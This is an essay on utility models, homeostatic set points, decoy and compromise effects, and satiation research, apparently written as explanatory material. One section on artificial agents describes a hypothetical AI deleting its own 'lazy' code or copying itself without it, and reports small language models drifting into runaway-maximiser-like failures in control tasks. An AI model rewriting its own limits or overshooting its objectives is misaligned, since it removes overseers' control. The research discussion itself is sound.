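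Learning allows the agent to act before it deviates from its set point, which a simple thermostat can't do. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same signal. Their temperature dropped significantly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, since they had learned to warm themselves up in advance. The simulated agent learns the same response because warming up early reduces the total deviation from the set point over the following hours.

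### The utility function behind the drive

The rewards of the three servings add up to 27, which is also the total fall in drive, from 36 to 9. The totals match because the drive after each serving is the drive before the next one, so the intermediate values cancel and only the first and last remain. With fixed set points, the agent therefore has a utility function over internal states, −D(H), and the set point is the state with the highest utility.

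On any one occasion, the diner ranks the dishes on a menu by the state each would leave her in. Adding another dish doesn't change those states, so her choices satisfy contraction consistency. A fixed set point therefore can't explain the switch from pie to brownies.

If only the first and last states matter, however, the agent has no reason to hurry. Suppose the diner can eat two servings now, for rewards of 27 and 9. She could also let her food level fall from 4 to 1, for a reward of −45, and then eat three servings, for rewards of 45, 27 and 9. Both plans bring her to the set point with a total reward of 36, even though she nearly starves in the second.

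Discounting solves this problem. With the weight δ from the discounted utility model, and Dₜ as the drive after t periods, the discounted sum of rewards is

D₀ − (1 − δ)(D₁ + δD₂ + δ²D₃ + …)

With δ at 0.9, each period reduces the diner's total reward by a tenth of the drive left at the end of it, with later periods counting for less. If she doesn't get hungry again afterwards, eating at once is worth 35.1 and fasting first only 23.9. Keramati and Gutkin prove in general that, with discounting, the plan that collects the most reward also keeps the discounted deviations from the set points smallest. The agent is then maximising discounted utility, where each period's utility is −D(H) and the internal state is the stock left by past consumption.

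Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this explains why animals discount future rewards at all. The explanation works only if the brain treats the fall in drive as the reward. An agent that instead tried to minimize its total drive over the day would eat at once even without discounting.

The rewards also match the fall in drive only if the agent correctly judges the food's effect. Keramati and Gutkin think that animals estimate this effect from taste and smell, and they cite an experiment in which thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. For one group, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and these animals soon switched to it, then stopped pecking once they had drunk enough. For the other group, it delivered the same amount through a tube into the stomach, and these animals never switched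 to it, although the water would have relieved their thirst just as well.

The diner can also make the opposite mistake with saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no calories. If it tastes to her like 3 units of food, every portion gives her a reward of 27 but leaves her food level at 4. Her rewards can then add up without limit although her drive never falls, and they no longer correspond to any utility function over her internal states.

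### When hunger returns

By evening the diner's food level is back at 4, and a serving of the same food is worth 27 again, as it will be tomorrow and in ten years. This seems about right for food in general. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *Re SMTM* (2025) that he has eaten 40,000 meals and still wants another. But the model explains only satiation, not the loss of value through familiarity, so it can't explain why someone gets tired of a particular mustard or a song they enjoyed six weeks ago.

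One way to add such a loss is to let the set point move. If a year of rich meals raises the diner's set point from 10 to 13, a food level of 10, which used to satisfy her, now leaves her with a drive of 9. At a level of 4, a serving is worth 81 − 36 = 45, up from 27, as in habit formation. If her set point fell to 7 instead, the serving would be worth only 9, but so would a serving of anything else that raised the same variable. Neither change would therefore make her tire of one mustard and grow fond of another.

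A separate drive for novelty can do that. Suppose a listener's need for novelty has a set point of 10, and she starts every morning at 4. A new song adds 3 units and is worth 27. Once she knows it fairly well, it adds 2 units and is worth 20, and when she knows every note, it adds 1 unit and is worth 11. Another song she hasn't heard is still worth 27. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (Pihlakas, 2025) likewise describes novelty as a need that can be satisfied for a day but returns the next.

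Both changes require a record of the past, because the moving set point has to follow what the diner is used to and the listener's drive has to depend on how often she has heard each song. Keramati and Gutkin's model has no such record, since they suggest that evolution determines the set points and the exponents. Adding one makes it another utility function with a memory of past consumption. Its advantage over a general habit stock is that biologists can measure some of its variables, such as blood sugar, without looking at what the animal chooses, although nobody has a comparable measure of a listener's need for novelty.

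### Goals as set points

The neuroscientists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield extended the idea beyond bodily needs in *Where Does Value Come From?* (2019). Designers usually specify the reward for an artificial agent, but nobody specifies it for an animal. Juechems and Summerfield argue that animals and people keep track of where they are and where they want to be on several dimensions, and value whatever reduces the distance. The value of the same thing can therefore depend on how far someone is from the goal.

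However, the right measure of distance may depend on the goal. Suppose someone is saving €600 for a bicycle. With squared distance, the first €100 reduces her drive by 110,000 and the last €100 by only 10,000. That pattern makes sense for hunger, because half a meal is much better than none. But she can't buy the bicycle with €500, so the last €100 should matter at least as much as the first.

Goals are also harder to identify than set points for temperature or blood sugar. As with redescribed outcomes, the theory makes predictions only if we know the person's goals from another source, such as what she said she was saving for.

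### Control loops as a theory of the mind

Byrnes makes a similar complaint about pleasure in his response to *The Mind in the Wheel*, a series of posts by the blog SlimeMoldTimeMold that uses feedback loops, called "governors", to explain most of psychology. According to the series, correcting an error makes people happy. Byrnes thinks this works for eating when hungry, but that extending it to everything else requires inventing errors. For example, someone who enjoys a beautiful view would have to be correcting a shortage of beautiful views. Byrnes prefers to define pleasure as a signal in the brain that something good is happening, and he counts correcting an imbalance as one important case.

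He agrees that the brain contains feedback control, but doubts that it usually has a simple set point. His example is a group of neurons in the hypothalamus closely involved in hunger. A hormone from the empty stomach excites them, while hormones from a full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. These neurons influence how much pain the animal can bear, how much energy it uses to keep warm, and probably how hungry it feels. This is certainly feedback, but there is no obvious place where the brain compares one number with another.

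Byrnes also disagrees with the series' claim that the governors vote directly for actions. He thinks they contribute to reward signals, and that people then learn from those rewards and plan ahead. One of his reasons is that he sometimes avoids drinking so that he won't need the toilet later. At that moment his bladder is empty and the governor that monitors it has no error to correct, so it is hard to see why it would vote for anything. Keramati and Gutkin's model has the same two stages as Byrnes's account, so this objection doesn't apply to it, although he would presumably reject its definition of reward as too narrow.

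His criticism also bears on pjeby's tolerances. A slightly hungry person usually won't leave the house to get a meal. The series proposes a gate that blocks any need below some minimum strength, which is much like saying the hunger is within tolerance. Byrnes thinks the person compares going out with staying at home, and that a little hunger doesn't outweigh the effort. Putting a sandwich on the table would distinguish the two explanations. The person should eat it if he is weighing hunger against effort, but not if his hunger is too weak to pass the gate.

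### Set points for artificial agents

In AI safety, a standard worry is that an agent told to maximise something, such as the number of paperclips, would sacrifice everything else to get more. Pihlakas proposes giving AI systems several objectives, each with a set point, and penalising the squared distance from each set point. Too much would then be as bad as too little, and the penalty for neglecting one objective would soon exceed what the agent could gain by perfecting another. An agent that had to make 100 paperclips would make them and then stop. Pihlakas also expects such an agent to be less inclined to resist human correction, because its designers would build it on the assumption that its set points can change.

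But a limit on the objective doesn't by itself limit the effort that an agent puts into it. Suppose the agent has its 100 paperclips and there is one chance in 10,000 that someone will steal them all. The theft would make the squared distance 10,000, so the expected penalty is 1, the same as for being one paperclip short for certain. The agent still has a reason to guard the bin. One could make it too lazy to bother, but Byrnes objects that a lazy AI might remove the lazy part of its own code, or make a copy without it, since this takes little effort and slightly improves the results.

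When a commenter raised this objection, Pihlakas replied that the copy would have a downside, because building excessive defences would harm the original agent's other objectives, and a properly designed agent would take that into account. He added that he considers set points necessary but not sufficient for safe AI. His reply about the copy holds only if the other objectives cover everything the defences might damage, and choosing such objectives is a large part of the original problem.

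*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tests whether language models can follow objectives of this kind. In the simplest task, the model has to keep a level near a target. At each step it decides how many units to add, and the level then changes by a random amount between −5 and +3. The model earns one point for each unit it adds. When the level is more than 10 units from the target, the model also loses 10 points for each unit of that distance, so it loses 200 points at every step while the level is 20 units too high. Adding about one unit per step balances the random changes on average. In other tasks, the model has to control two levels, increase two totals evenly, or harvest a renewable resource.

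In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta had Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each play ten rounds of 100 steps per task. The models succeeded throughout some rounds, but in many they behaved sensibly for tens of steps before going wrong. They pushed a level far beyond its target, sometimes by increasing amounts, neglected one of two objectives, or repeated a pattern that the task didn't call for, and they usually didn't recover.

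These were small models from 2024, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified the patterns partly by reading the logs themselves. They describe the failures as resembling runaway maximisation, but suggest that the models may have been imitating their own earlier actions, which would produce similar behaviour without any drive to maximise. The results also do not show whether set points would make an AI system safer, because the models received their targets only in a prompt, whereas Pihlakas proposes agents built or trained to pursue them.

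## What experiments on context-dependent choice show

A set point can't explain why a third dessert changes the choice between the first two, and neither can a habit or a fixed checklist. Range weights, deliberation and rationales that vary with the menu can, but they disagree about which third options should matter, and about whether these should help or hurt the option they resemble. Psychologists and marketing researchers have run experiments on this for about fifty years. Most of the experiments use three options that differ on two attributes and look for one of three effects:

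- In the attraction effect, adding a decoy makes people more likely to choose the option that clearly beats it, called the target. The decoy doesn't lose clearly to the other original option, called the competitor.
- In the compromise effect, adding an extreme option makes the option that is now in the middle more popular.
- In the similarity effect, adding an option about as good as one of the originals, and much like it, takes choices mainly from the one it resembles.

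### What each effect violates

Tversky demonstrated the similarity effect in 1972, and for some years researchers expected any new option to take share mostly from the option most similar to it. Huber, Payne and Puto, in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982), found that a new option can instead increase the share of a similar option that is clearly better. In 1989, Itamar Simonson demonstrated the compromise effect, in which an option gains share when it becomes the middle choice.

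*Deviations of rational choice* describes Simonson and Tversky's demonstration of the attraction effect. They offered one group a choice between $6 and a nice pen, and 36% took the pen. They offered another group the same choice with a plain pen as a third option. Only 2% took the plain pen, but 46% took the nice one.

*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* formally states two conditions that help in judging such results. The stronger condition requires the ratio between the shares of two options to stay the same when a third is added. The weaker one, called regularity, requires only that a new option never increase the share of an old one. The pen results violate the stronger condition because the ratio of nice-pen choices to money choices rose from 0.56 to 0.88, and they violate regularity because the nice pen's share rose by 10 percentage points.

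Regularity is the condition that matters for testing utility functions, because a group of people who each have a fixed utility function can violate the other condition. Suppose 60 of 100 tenants prefer a quiet flat to a bright one. If a nearly identical quiet flat becomes available and half of those 60 choose it, the ratio of tenants choosing the first quiet flat to tenants choosing the bright one falls from 1.5 to 0.75, although no tenant has changed her mind about the original flats. The similarity effect therefore counts against models in which everyone has the same utilities plus independent random errors, but not against menu-independent utility functions as such.

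No mixture of people with fixed utility functions can produce the result with the pens. Adding a plain pen to the options wouldn't make anyone with such a function switch to the nice one. So, apart from chance differences between the groups, the plain pen must have changed the choice of at least one person in ten.

The compromise effect is often weaker evidence against fixed preferences than it seems. In an experiment that Simonson and Tversky published in 1992, people split evenly between a camera at about $170 and a better one at about $240. When a third camera at about $470 was also available, 57% chose the middle one, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive. People now chose the middle camera more than twice as often as the cheapest, but its share had risen by only 7 points. The cheapest camera had lost 28 points, and the most expensive one accounts for the other 21. The people who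 chose the most expensive camera might have had a fixed, if slightly odd, ranking all along, with that camera first, the cheapest second and the middle one last.

### Mouldy apples

For about thirty years the attraction effect looked easy to produce. Then Frederick, Lee and Baskin argued in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) that it may occur only when numbers describe every attribute, as with a toaster oven that scores 7.2 for durability and 5.5 for ease of cleaning. They usually found no effect when people tasted a drink or judged hotel rooms from photographs and prices. In one test, people chose between pictures of apples and oranges, with a mouldy apple or a bruised orange as the decoy. Yang and Lynn independently reported the same year that pictures and verbal descriptions didn't produce the effect either. One of their menus offered Coca-Cola and Sprite, with drinks called "Cola" and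 "Refreshe" as decoys.

Huber, Payne and Puto answered the criticism in 2014, as did Simonson. According to Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, their main points were that the effect requires people to see that the target is better than the decoy, and that the decoy mustn't be repulsive. A mouldy apple may well put people off apples, and someone who likes Refreshe doesn't see it as an inferior Sprite. This seems a fair defence of the effect's existence, but it narrows the effect's scope considerably, because shoppers often can't compare products so easily.

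Context effects also occur when options aren't described with numbers. Trueblood and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, found them when people judged which of several rectangles had the largest area. This task didn't involve owning anything or justifying a purchase, so explanations that depend on owning or buying things can't fully explain context effects. According to Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, researchers have also found the attraction effect in hummingbirds, honeybees and slime moulds.

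The perceptual version isn't very dependable, though. Frederick and his colleagues failed to reproduce the rectangle result with picnickers, but several later teams did reproduce it. *Perceptual Decoys Do Not Reliably Bias Choice* adapted a task that had produced the effect in rhesus macaques and gave 50 people 400 trials each. It found no reliable effect, contrary to its preregistered prediction.

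### The largest experiment

Hasan and colleagues agreed on their design with a journal's reviewers before collecting data. They recruited 2,293 people in the United States online, who each answered 12 questions about consumer goods. Of these, 1,996 chose among three options, and the rest saw only the target and the competitor. The decoy was a worse version of sometimes one product and sometimes its rival. They also varied whether people saw numbers or bar graphs, whether the table was laid out by product or by attribute, and the order of the three options, which made 24 conditions in all.

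Their measure was the target's share of the choices that went to either the target or the competitor. With no effect, this share should be 50%. It averaged about 60% and was significantly above 50% in 23 of the 24 conditions. In the other condition, which used bar graphs and put the competitor between the target and the decoy, it was 54%.

The choice of products probably inflates the average. Hasan and colleagues picked two of them, paper towels and highlighters, for their strong effects in an earlier experiment, where the target's share was about 80%. With three new products (flats, cars and laptops), the result was significant in only 11 of the 24 conditions. The effect may still have been present in the other 13, because each condition had about 450 choices among the new products, enough to reliably detect a target share of 61% but not much less.

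Hasan and colleagues expected from earlier studies that decoys would take 5 to 10% of choices, so a target share of 60% corresponds to roughly 54 to 57% of all choices. Each product is the target half the time, and without a decoy the two products' shares add up to 100%, so the target's average share would be 50%. Under regularity, adding a decoy can't increase a product's share, so that average couldn't rise above 50%. The result therefore violates regularity, and fixed utility functions can't explain it even if tastes differ between people.

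But the violation is small. On the same assumptions, at least 8 to 14% of choices must depend on which product the decoy resembles, and fixed utility functions could still account for the rest. The true figure could be higher, since some people may switch in the opposite direction and cancel out other people's switches.

*Where are the context effects?* (Cai and Pleskac, 2023), a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, supports the same conclusion. All three effects reliably changed the relative shares of the original options, but the attraction and compromise effects only weakly increased an option's absolute share. A mixture of fixed utility functions can't explain an increase in absolute share, so reporting only relative shares makes the case against such functions look stronger than it is.

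### Order, scale and knowledge

*The elusiveness of context effects in decision making* (Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, 2021) reviews the small and seemingly irrelevant changes to an experiment that can weaken or even reverse a context effect. The reversal of the attraction effect, in which the decoy hurts the option it resembles, is called the "repulsion effect".

The order of the options is one such change. Evans and colleagues reanalyzed data from an earlier rectangle experiment and found a strong attraction effect in three of the six possible orders, a strong repulsion effect in two, and little or no effect in the sixth. The average across all six was a small attraction effect. In the 2025 experiment, no order produced repulsion, but the attraction effect was weakest when the competitor stood between the target and the decoy, and strongest when the decoy came first and the target second.

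A simple explanation for that last result is that people compare neighbouring options more often, which makes it easier to notice that the target beats the decoy. A falling aspiration level would produce a similar result, because someone who starts at one end, rejects the decoy and lowers her standards should be readier to accept the target next. But a decoy at the far end should then have no effect, because she would already have chosen, and Hasan and colleagues found an attraction effect in all six orders.

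The menu and the frame interact. The same three laptops can produce a larger or smaller effect depending on where they appear on the page. The main models of these effects, in their original form, take only attribute values as inputs, so they make no prediction about layout.

Some other results suggest that people rely on the decoy when they find the trade-off hard. Hayes and colleagues found a weaker effect when both attributes used the same scale, which lets people directly compare a 7 on one with a 5 on the other. Hasan and colleagues scored their new products this way, and offer this as one reason why those products were less affected. Lang lists one study in which being able to try a sample of the product weakened the effect, and another in which the effect was weaker among people who knew more about the product. The other studies of product knowledge on Lang's list found mixed results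 or no clear difference.

Dean and colleagues' information account would lead us to expect this pattern, since people who know what they want have nothing to learn from a decoy. The account can also explain the results with rectangles, since someone may be unsure whether the tall rectangle is larger than the wide one but certain that the tall one is larger than a slightly smaller tall one. Repulsion is harder to explain this way. Liu and Trueblood had people choose between tasks that differed in difficulty and length, and found a weak repulsion effect in every format they tried.

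### Which models predicted the effects

The table gives the position of each model if "attraction" and "compromise" mean a rise in an option's absolute share.

| Model | Attraction | Compromise | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed utility functions that differ between people | contradicted | contradicted | can fit |
| Elimination by aspects, in random order | contradicted | contradicted | predicted |
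| Comparisons applied in sequence | only with cyclic choices | only with cyclic choices | can fit if people differ |
| Range weights (a wide range counts for less) | predicted | no effect if evenly spaced | can fit if people differ |
| Focusing (a wide range counts for more) | opposite predicted | no effect if evenly spaced | can fit if people differ |
| Decision field theory | produced by design | produced by design | produced by design |
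| Several rationales | can fit | can fit | can fit |

The table has no row for loss aversion because its prediction depends on the reference point. If the reference point is what people already have, or what they correctly expect to get, a dominated decoy should not affect their choice. The attraction effect contradicts this version of loss aversion.

The pen experiment shows how demanding the third row is. Suppose someone takes $6 over the nice pen, but takes the nice pen when the plain one is also offered. In a sequence of comparisons, an option that wins each of its pairs must also win on the longer menu. The $6 beats the nice pen but loses on the longer menu, so it must lose to the plain pen. At least 10% of people would have to prefer the plain pen to $6 and $6 to the nice pen. One could check by offering a third group only the plain pen and the money. It would be surprising if that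 many people chose the plain pen, let alone wanted it more than the nice one.

Range weights did better, since they predict in advance which decoys should work. The dark flat helps the quiet one because it widens the range of light, which makes a given difference in light count for less. In a laboratory experiment published in 2022, Jason Somerville tested range weights against focusing by varying the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products. When a price increase widened the range of prices on the menu, people bought more. Range weights predict this, because a wider range makes each dollar count for less, while focusing predicts that people would buy less. The result is unusually good evidence for a particular alternative because the two models made opposite predictions.

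The compromise effect is harder for such models to explain. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proves a similar limitation for a model in which the probability of choosing an option depends on the sum of its ranks on each attribute. Suppose each flat gets a point for every flat it beats on each attribute. The quiet flat (6, 2) and the bright flat (2, 6) get one point each when they are the only options. Adding a decoy at (5, 1) gives the quiet flat three points and the bright flat two, which is an attraction effect. Adding a compromise at (4, 4) instead gives all three flats two points, because coming second on both attributes earns the same total as coming first on one and last on the other.

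A modeller can always account for context effects by adding terms to the utility function. In *DeepHalo* (2026), a neural network model of choice, an option's utility includes a term for each other option on the menu and one for each pair of other options. A positive term for a decoy represents attraction, a negative term for a similar option represents the similarity effect, and a positive term for a pair of extremes represents compromise. With ten desserts, the pairs alone need 360 terms. The formula is convenient for recording these effects, but it doesn't determine which terms should be positive.

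Srivastava and Schrater can also accommodate all three effects, in their case by making assumptions about which menus people have seen before. To produce the attraction effect, they assume that the longer menu reminds people of additional evidence in the target's favour. That could be true, but testing it would require records of the menus people have seen.

Decision field theory deserves more credit than these because it explains the three effects together, with one process. Across studies, attraction and compromise tend to occur together, and the similarity effect tends to be weak where they are strong. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if each effect had a separate cause. The theory deserves no extra credit for the effects themselves, since all three were well known by 2001, when Roe and colleagues published the version for three or more options.

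*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) explains context effects by the difficulty of comparing options that involve large trade-offs. The quiet flat is hard to compare with the bright one because each is 4 points better on something, but easy to compare with the dark one because there is no trade-off. According to the paper, this predicts how a decoy's effect varies with its position, including patterns that existing models with context-dependent values can't capture. As in the information account, people may have stable values but be bad at working them out. If that is right, a violation of regularity in behaviour doesn't show that the underlying utility function depends on the menu.

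### Does a valuable distractor make choices worse?

If the brain divides each option's value by the total value of all the options, as divisive normalisation proposes, a more valuable third option should make people worse at telling the other two apart. In 2013, Kenway Louie, Mel Khaw and Paul Glimcher reported this effect in people choosing between snacks. Sebastian Gluth and colleagues repeated the experiment and reported in 2020 that they couldn't reproduce the effect, although valuable third options did attract people's gaze.

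*Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* reanalysed related experiments in which people saw a third option that they then couldn't choose. It found a modest effect in the direction that normalisation predicts, but the result is ambiguous because the distractor could also have produced attraction or repulsion in 84% of the trials with three options. Changing a distractor's total value may also change whether it is clearly worse or clearly better than the best option. An experimenter who varies only that value, without noting which option the distractor resembles, therefore can't tell whether normalisation or comparison between the options caused the effect.

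A divisor that all the options share can't explain the attraction effect. Adding a slightly worse version of one laptop increases the divisor about as much as adding a slightly worse version of its rival, so the two decoys should affect the choice in the same way. But in the 2025 experiment, they pushed people in opposite directions.

### Real purchases

Most of these experiments asked people what they would buy without making them buy it. Lang reviewed 460 tests of 15 context effects from more than forty years of marketing research and considered the lack of real economic consequences their most serious shortcoming. When people had to pay for what they chose, the attraction effect was stronger in one study, while the compromise effect was weaker in two studies and not clearly different in a third. The option of buying nothing strengthened the attraction effect in one experiment with hypothetical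 choices, but in a later experiment with real purchases, the effect was significant only when people had to buy something.

Sales data record real choices instead of hypothetical ones, but they make attraction effects harder to identify. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* examined a large set of wine purchases in the UK. Buyers favoured wines that dominated others in the choice set, meaning they were both better and cheaper, and this preference was stronger when a wine dominated a larger share of the alternatives. But a shopper with a fixed utility function would also favour good, cheap wines, which tend to dominate more of the alternatives. The data would show an attraction effect only if the same wine at the same price sold better alongside wines it dominates than alongside equally unpopular wines it doesn't dominate.

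People who bought wine often showed much less of this bias. The information account predicts this difference, since frequent buyers have less to learn from the other wines on the shelf. If the bias were only a sensible taste for bargains, experienced buyers should show it too, unless they have their own ideas about which wines are good.

In 2011 Levon Barseghyan, Jeffrey Prince and Joshua Teitelbaum compared the deductibles that households chose for their car and home insurance. A deductible is the part of a loss that the customer pays, so choosing a high one suggests a tolerance for risk. They rejected the hypothesis that households are equally risk-averse in both contexts, and many households seemed more cautious about their homes.

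Cattaneo, Ma and Masatlioglu (2023), in *Context-Dependent Heterogeneous Preferences*, showed how one could measure the share of people who use a single utility function across two kinds of insurance. Suppose a driver takes the high deductible on each of two policies if her risk aversion is below a cut-off that depends on the policy's price. If she has the same risk aversion for both, the lower cut-off alone decides whether she takes both high deductibles, and a small change in the price of the other policy makes no difference. A driver who is more cautious about one risk than the other can be close to both cut-offs at once, so a small change in either price might change her choice. When prices change enough for the two cut-offs to pass each other, people with a single utility function abruptly stop responding to one price and start responding to the other. Other people's responses change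 smoothly, so researchers could estimate the share with a single function from the size of the jump. The result is theoretical, and applying it would require data with a lot of variation in prices.

Even a clear answer wouldn't settle whether choices depend on the menu. A household that fears a burst pipe more than a dented car can have one fixed utility function that takes the source of a loss into account, but not one defined over money alone.

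### Predicting choices the model hasn't seen

Different models can easily fit the same experiment. *Deviations of rational choice* uses one framework to explain the pen experiment in two ways. In the first, thinking of the plain pen makes the money less attractive. In the second, each pen makes the other more attractive. Both versions produce shares like those that Simonson and Tversky observed.

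*A map of decoy influence in multialternative economic choice* argues that it is hard to choose between models partly because of how researchers usually analyse their data. They choose one position for each type of decoy and summarise the results in about six numbers. Many models can match those numbers, so the only reason left to prefer one is that it seems simpler or more plausible. Cai and Pleskac found that nearly all studies have used much the same arrangement of options.

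Large data sets allow a stricter comparison of models, based on how well each predicts choices it wasn't fitted to. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues published a data set of nearly 10,000 choices between pairs of gambles. Neural networks that had to value each gamble separately predicted new choices less well than networks in which the value of one gamble could depend on the other. This is good evidence against models that value gambles separately, but no menu had a third option, so we can't use it to decide which account of decoys is right.

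A similar test with three options would fit each model to some positions of the decoy and test its predictions for the rest. This should distinguish at least two of the leading models. In Cai and Pleskac's simulations, decision field theory and a rival model of deliberation, the multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator, made very different predictions about how the three effects change as the options move. Like decision field theory, the rival model adds up comparisons between options, but it gives more weight to comparisons between similar ones.

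## What measurements of declining value show

To test whether a good loses value as it becomes familiar, researchers have fed people a single food until they stopped eating, played them the same chorus over and over, tracked household spending and surveyed lottery winners years after the draw. Decoy experiments usually can't test this, because participants choose between products they haven't used. The models that allow for past experience or bodily needs predict different results for these measurements, sometimes opposite ones.

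### What each model predicts

Suppose someone repeatedly consumes the same amount of a good. "Liking" is how much she enjoys that amount, and "wanting" is how much she would give for one more unit.

| Model | Liking | Wanting more | After a break | Similar goods | Going without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiation stock | falls | falls | value recovers | fall if they share the stock | doesn't hurt |
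| Habit stock | falls | usually rises | liking recovers as the habit fades | fall if they share the stock | hurts until the habit fades |
| Reference point that follows experience | falls | rises for units below the reference point | liking recovers if the reference point moves back | fall if they share the attribute | hurts more than getting the good pleased her |
| Aspiration level | unchanged | unchanged, but she may look for something better | depends on what else she finds | rejected if they score no higher | other options may not be good enough |
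| Fixed set point | falls as the need is met | falls | value recovers when the need returns | fall if they meet the same need | hurts as the need returns, whatever she had before |

Measures of wanting distinguish satiation from habit. We can tell a satiation stock from a set point by looking at which other goods lose value. A set point for energy makes all filling foods less attractive, whereas a satiation stock may belong to a single food. The modeller has to decide in advance which goods share a stock, because otherwise the model will fit any pattern.

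### Within a meal

Rolls, Rolls and colleagues (1981), in *Sensory Specific Satiety in Man*, had 32 students taste eight foods and rate their pleasantness from −2 to +2, eat one of the foods for lunch until they felt satisfied, and then taste and rate all eight again. Two minutes after the meal, the rating of the food they had eaten had fallen by 0.97 on average, and the ratings of the other foods by 0.27. After 20 minutes the falls were 0.83 and 0.26. The one exception was roast beef, which the students found as pleasant as before.

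In a second experiment, 24 students ate sausages or cheese on crackers and then received an unexpected second course. Their liking for the food they had just eaten fell by 1.06 points, and their rating of how much of it they wanted fell by 2 points, half the length of the scale. Students who got the other food as a second course ate 2,937 kilojoules of it, about twice the 1,394 eaten by those who got the same food again. Wanting fell along with liking, as the satiation and set-point models predict, whereas a habit stock would have increased wanting.

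A single set point for energy can't explain why the loss was so specific. Sausages and cheese on crackers have similar energy contents, yet eating one left most of the appetite for the other. The change also came within two minutes, before much digestion could have happened. *How flavour and appearance affect human feeding* cites a 1972 experiment in which cyclamate, a calorie-free sweetener, reduced the pleasantness of sugar solutions almost as much as glucose did. Giving each flavour its own set point would amount to giving each its own satiation stock.

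The loss spreads to some extent. Students who had eaten sausages also liked chicken less, but tended to like biscuits, raisins and bananas more. *Desire over Time* (Redden, 2015), a review of later research, reports that the loss extends to foods with the same flavour, texture, shape or smell. The most important quality varies with the food. With bread, hardness mattered more than flavour. Shoppers who bought crisps switched between flavours more than between brands.

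Value also depends partly on a general need, such as hunger. In *The psychological basis of reductions in food desire during satiety*, people ate a lunch of lasagne and ice cream, and their hunger fell from 77 to 22 on a 120-point scale. Their ratings of liking, wanting and wanting more all fell substantially.

*Savoring Satiety*, a 2025 experiment, shows declining value in choices as well as ratings. As people repeatedly drank glucose solution and water, they liked the glucose less and the water more, and in the second half of the experiment they chose water every time. The two drinks stayed the same throughout, so a change in the options can't explain the shift. A utility function could fit these choices only if it included more than the two drinks, such as thirst and recent sugar intake.

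### Recovery over weeks and months

Value returns faster for some goods than for others. Redden describes a study in which people ate the same macaroni cheese once a week for five weeks and showed no sign of tiring of it. But after hearing the chorus of their favourite song 20 times, people had apparently recovered little of their enjoyment three weeks later. A satiation stock that fades at the same speed for every good can't fit both results.

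People can also tire of foods over months. Rolls and de Waal (1985), in *Long-Term Sensory-Specific Satiety*, tested 48 Ethiopian men in a refugee settlement in Sudan. Half had been eating the camp's rations for about six months, and half for two days. Each man tasted three of the regular foods (a millet pancake, beans and milk made from powder) and three comparable foods from a local market:

| Time in the camp | Regular foods | Other foods |
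|---|---|---|
| About six months | 0.28 | 1.31 |
| Two days | 1.31 | 1.29 |

The scale again ran from −2 to +2. Both groups had eaten the rations for at least the previous two days, so what they had eaten that morning can't explain the difference. A general loss of pleasure in food can't explain it either, because the long-stay men rated the other foods as highly as the newcomers did. Comparing different men is a weakness, but the residents' behaviour also supports the finding. They often traded their rations for smaller amounts of less nutritious food to vary their diet. If six months of eating millet had formed a habit that made them want more of it, they should have been reluctant to trade it away.

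People also differ in how they tire of things. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* distinguishes three groups, whose enjoyment stays flat, falls steadily, or drops early. Averaging the three groups could produce a smooth satiation curve that doesn't describe anyone in the sample.

### Consumption as people remember it

In the satiation formula, the stock depends on how much someone consumed and how long ago. Several of the experiments Redden reviews changed people's satiation while keeping both the same. People who ate jelly beans labelled by specific flavour, such as cherry or lemon, tired of them more slowly than people who ate the same assortment labelled only as jelly beans. An on-screen clock that ran too fast increased satiation with other goods, because it made the last occasion seem more recent. Imagining eating something could also produce satiation.

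Galak and Redden (2018), in *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline*, accordingly sort the causes into physiological feedback, changes in perception, and self-reflection (what people think about their own consumption). The jelly-bean labels complicate the division between context and adaptation because they are a frame, yet they affect how fast the value of each additional bean declines. A model can predict that effect only if it uses the repetition a person perceives.

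Redden cites research showing that people with amnesia satiate less because they don't remember what they have eaten. But in 2008 Suzanne Higgs and colleagues found that amnesic patients who ate several meals in succession still came to like a food less than other foods after eating it. Some satiation may therefore not depend on conscious memory, and the decision to start another meal may depend on a different record of past eating than the pleasantness of a particular food does.

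### Habits in household spending

Economists use spending over longer periods to estimate γ, the fraction of the habit that people subtract from present consumption (0.5 in the earlier example). People with such habits adjust their spending gradually, so faster growth in one period predicts faster growth in the next. Economists can estimate γ from the strength of that relationship.

*Habit formation in consumption* (Havranek, Rusnák and Sokolova, 2017) collected 597 estimates of the strength of habit formation from 81 published studies, with an average of 0.4. Estimates averaged 0.6 in studies of whole economies but only 0.1 in studies of individual households. The gap was still 0.5 after the researchers controlled for 30 differences between the studies, such as country and method.

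The difference matters because habit models describe individual people. An earlier version by Havránek, Rusnák and Sokolova (2015), with 567 estimates, separates habits based on a person's own past consumption from those based on other people's consumption. The 154 household-level estimates for own consumption averaged 0.03, with a median of zero, while the 36 for other people's consumption averaged 0.40. If that is right, people compare themselves with their neighbours much more than with their own past, and adaptation to a good explains little of their spending.

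However, an estimate of zero doesn't prove that past consumption has no effect. Someone who bought shoes last month needs no shoes this month, and someone who has just had a large meal wants a smaller one next. Both effects make spending fall after a rise, which lowers the estimate. Habits raise it, so the opposing effects may cancel out. In monthly data, where more goods outlast a single period, estimates are about 0.3 lower than in quarterly data. Household studies also often cover only food and only a few years.

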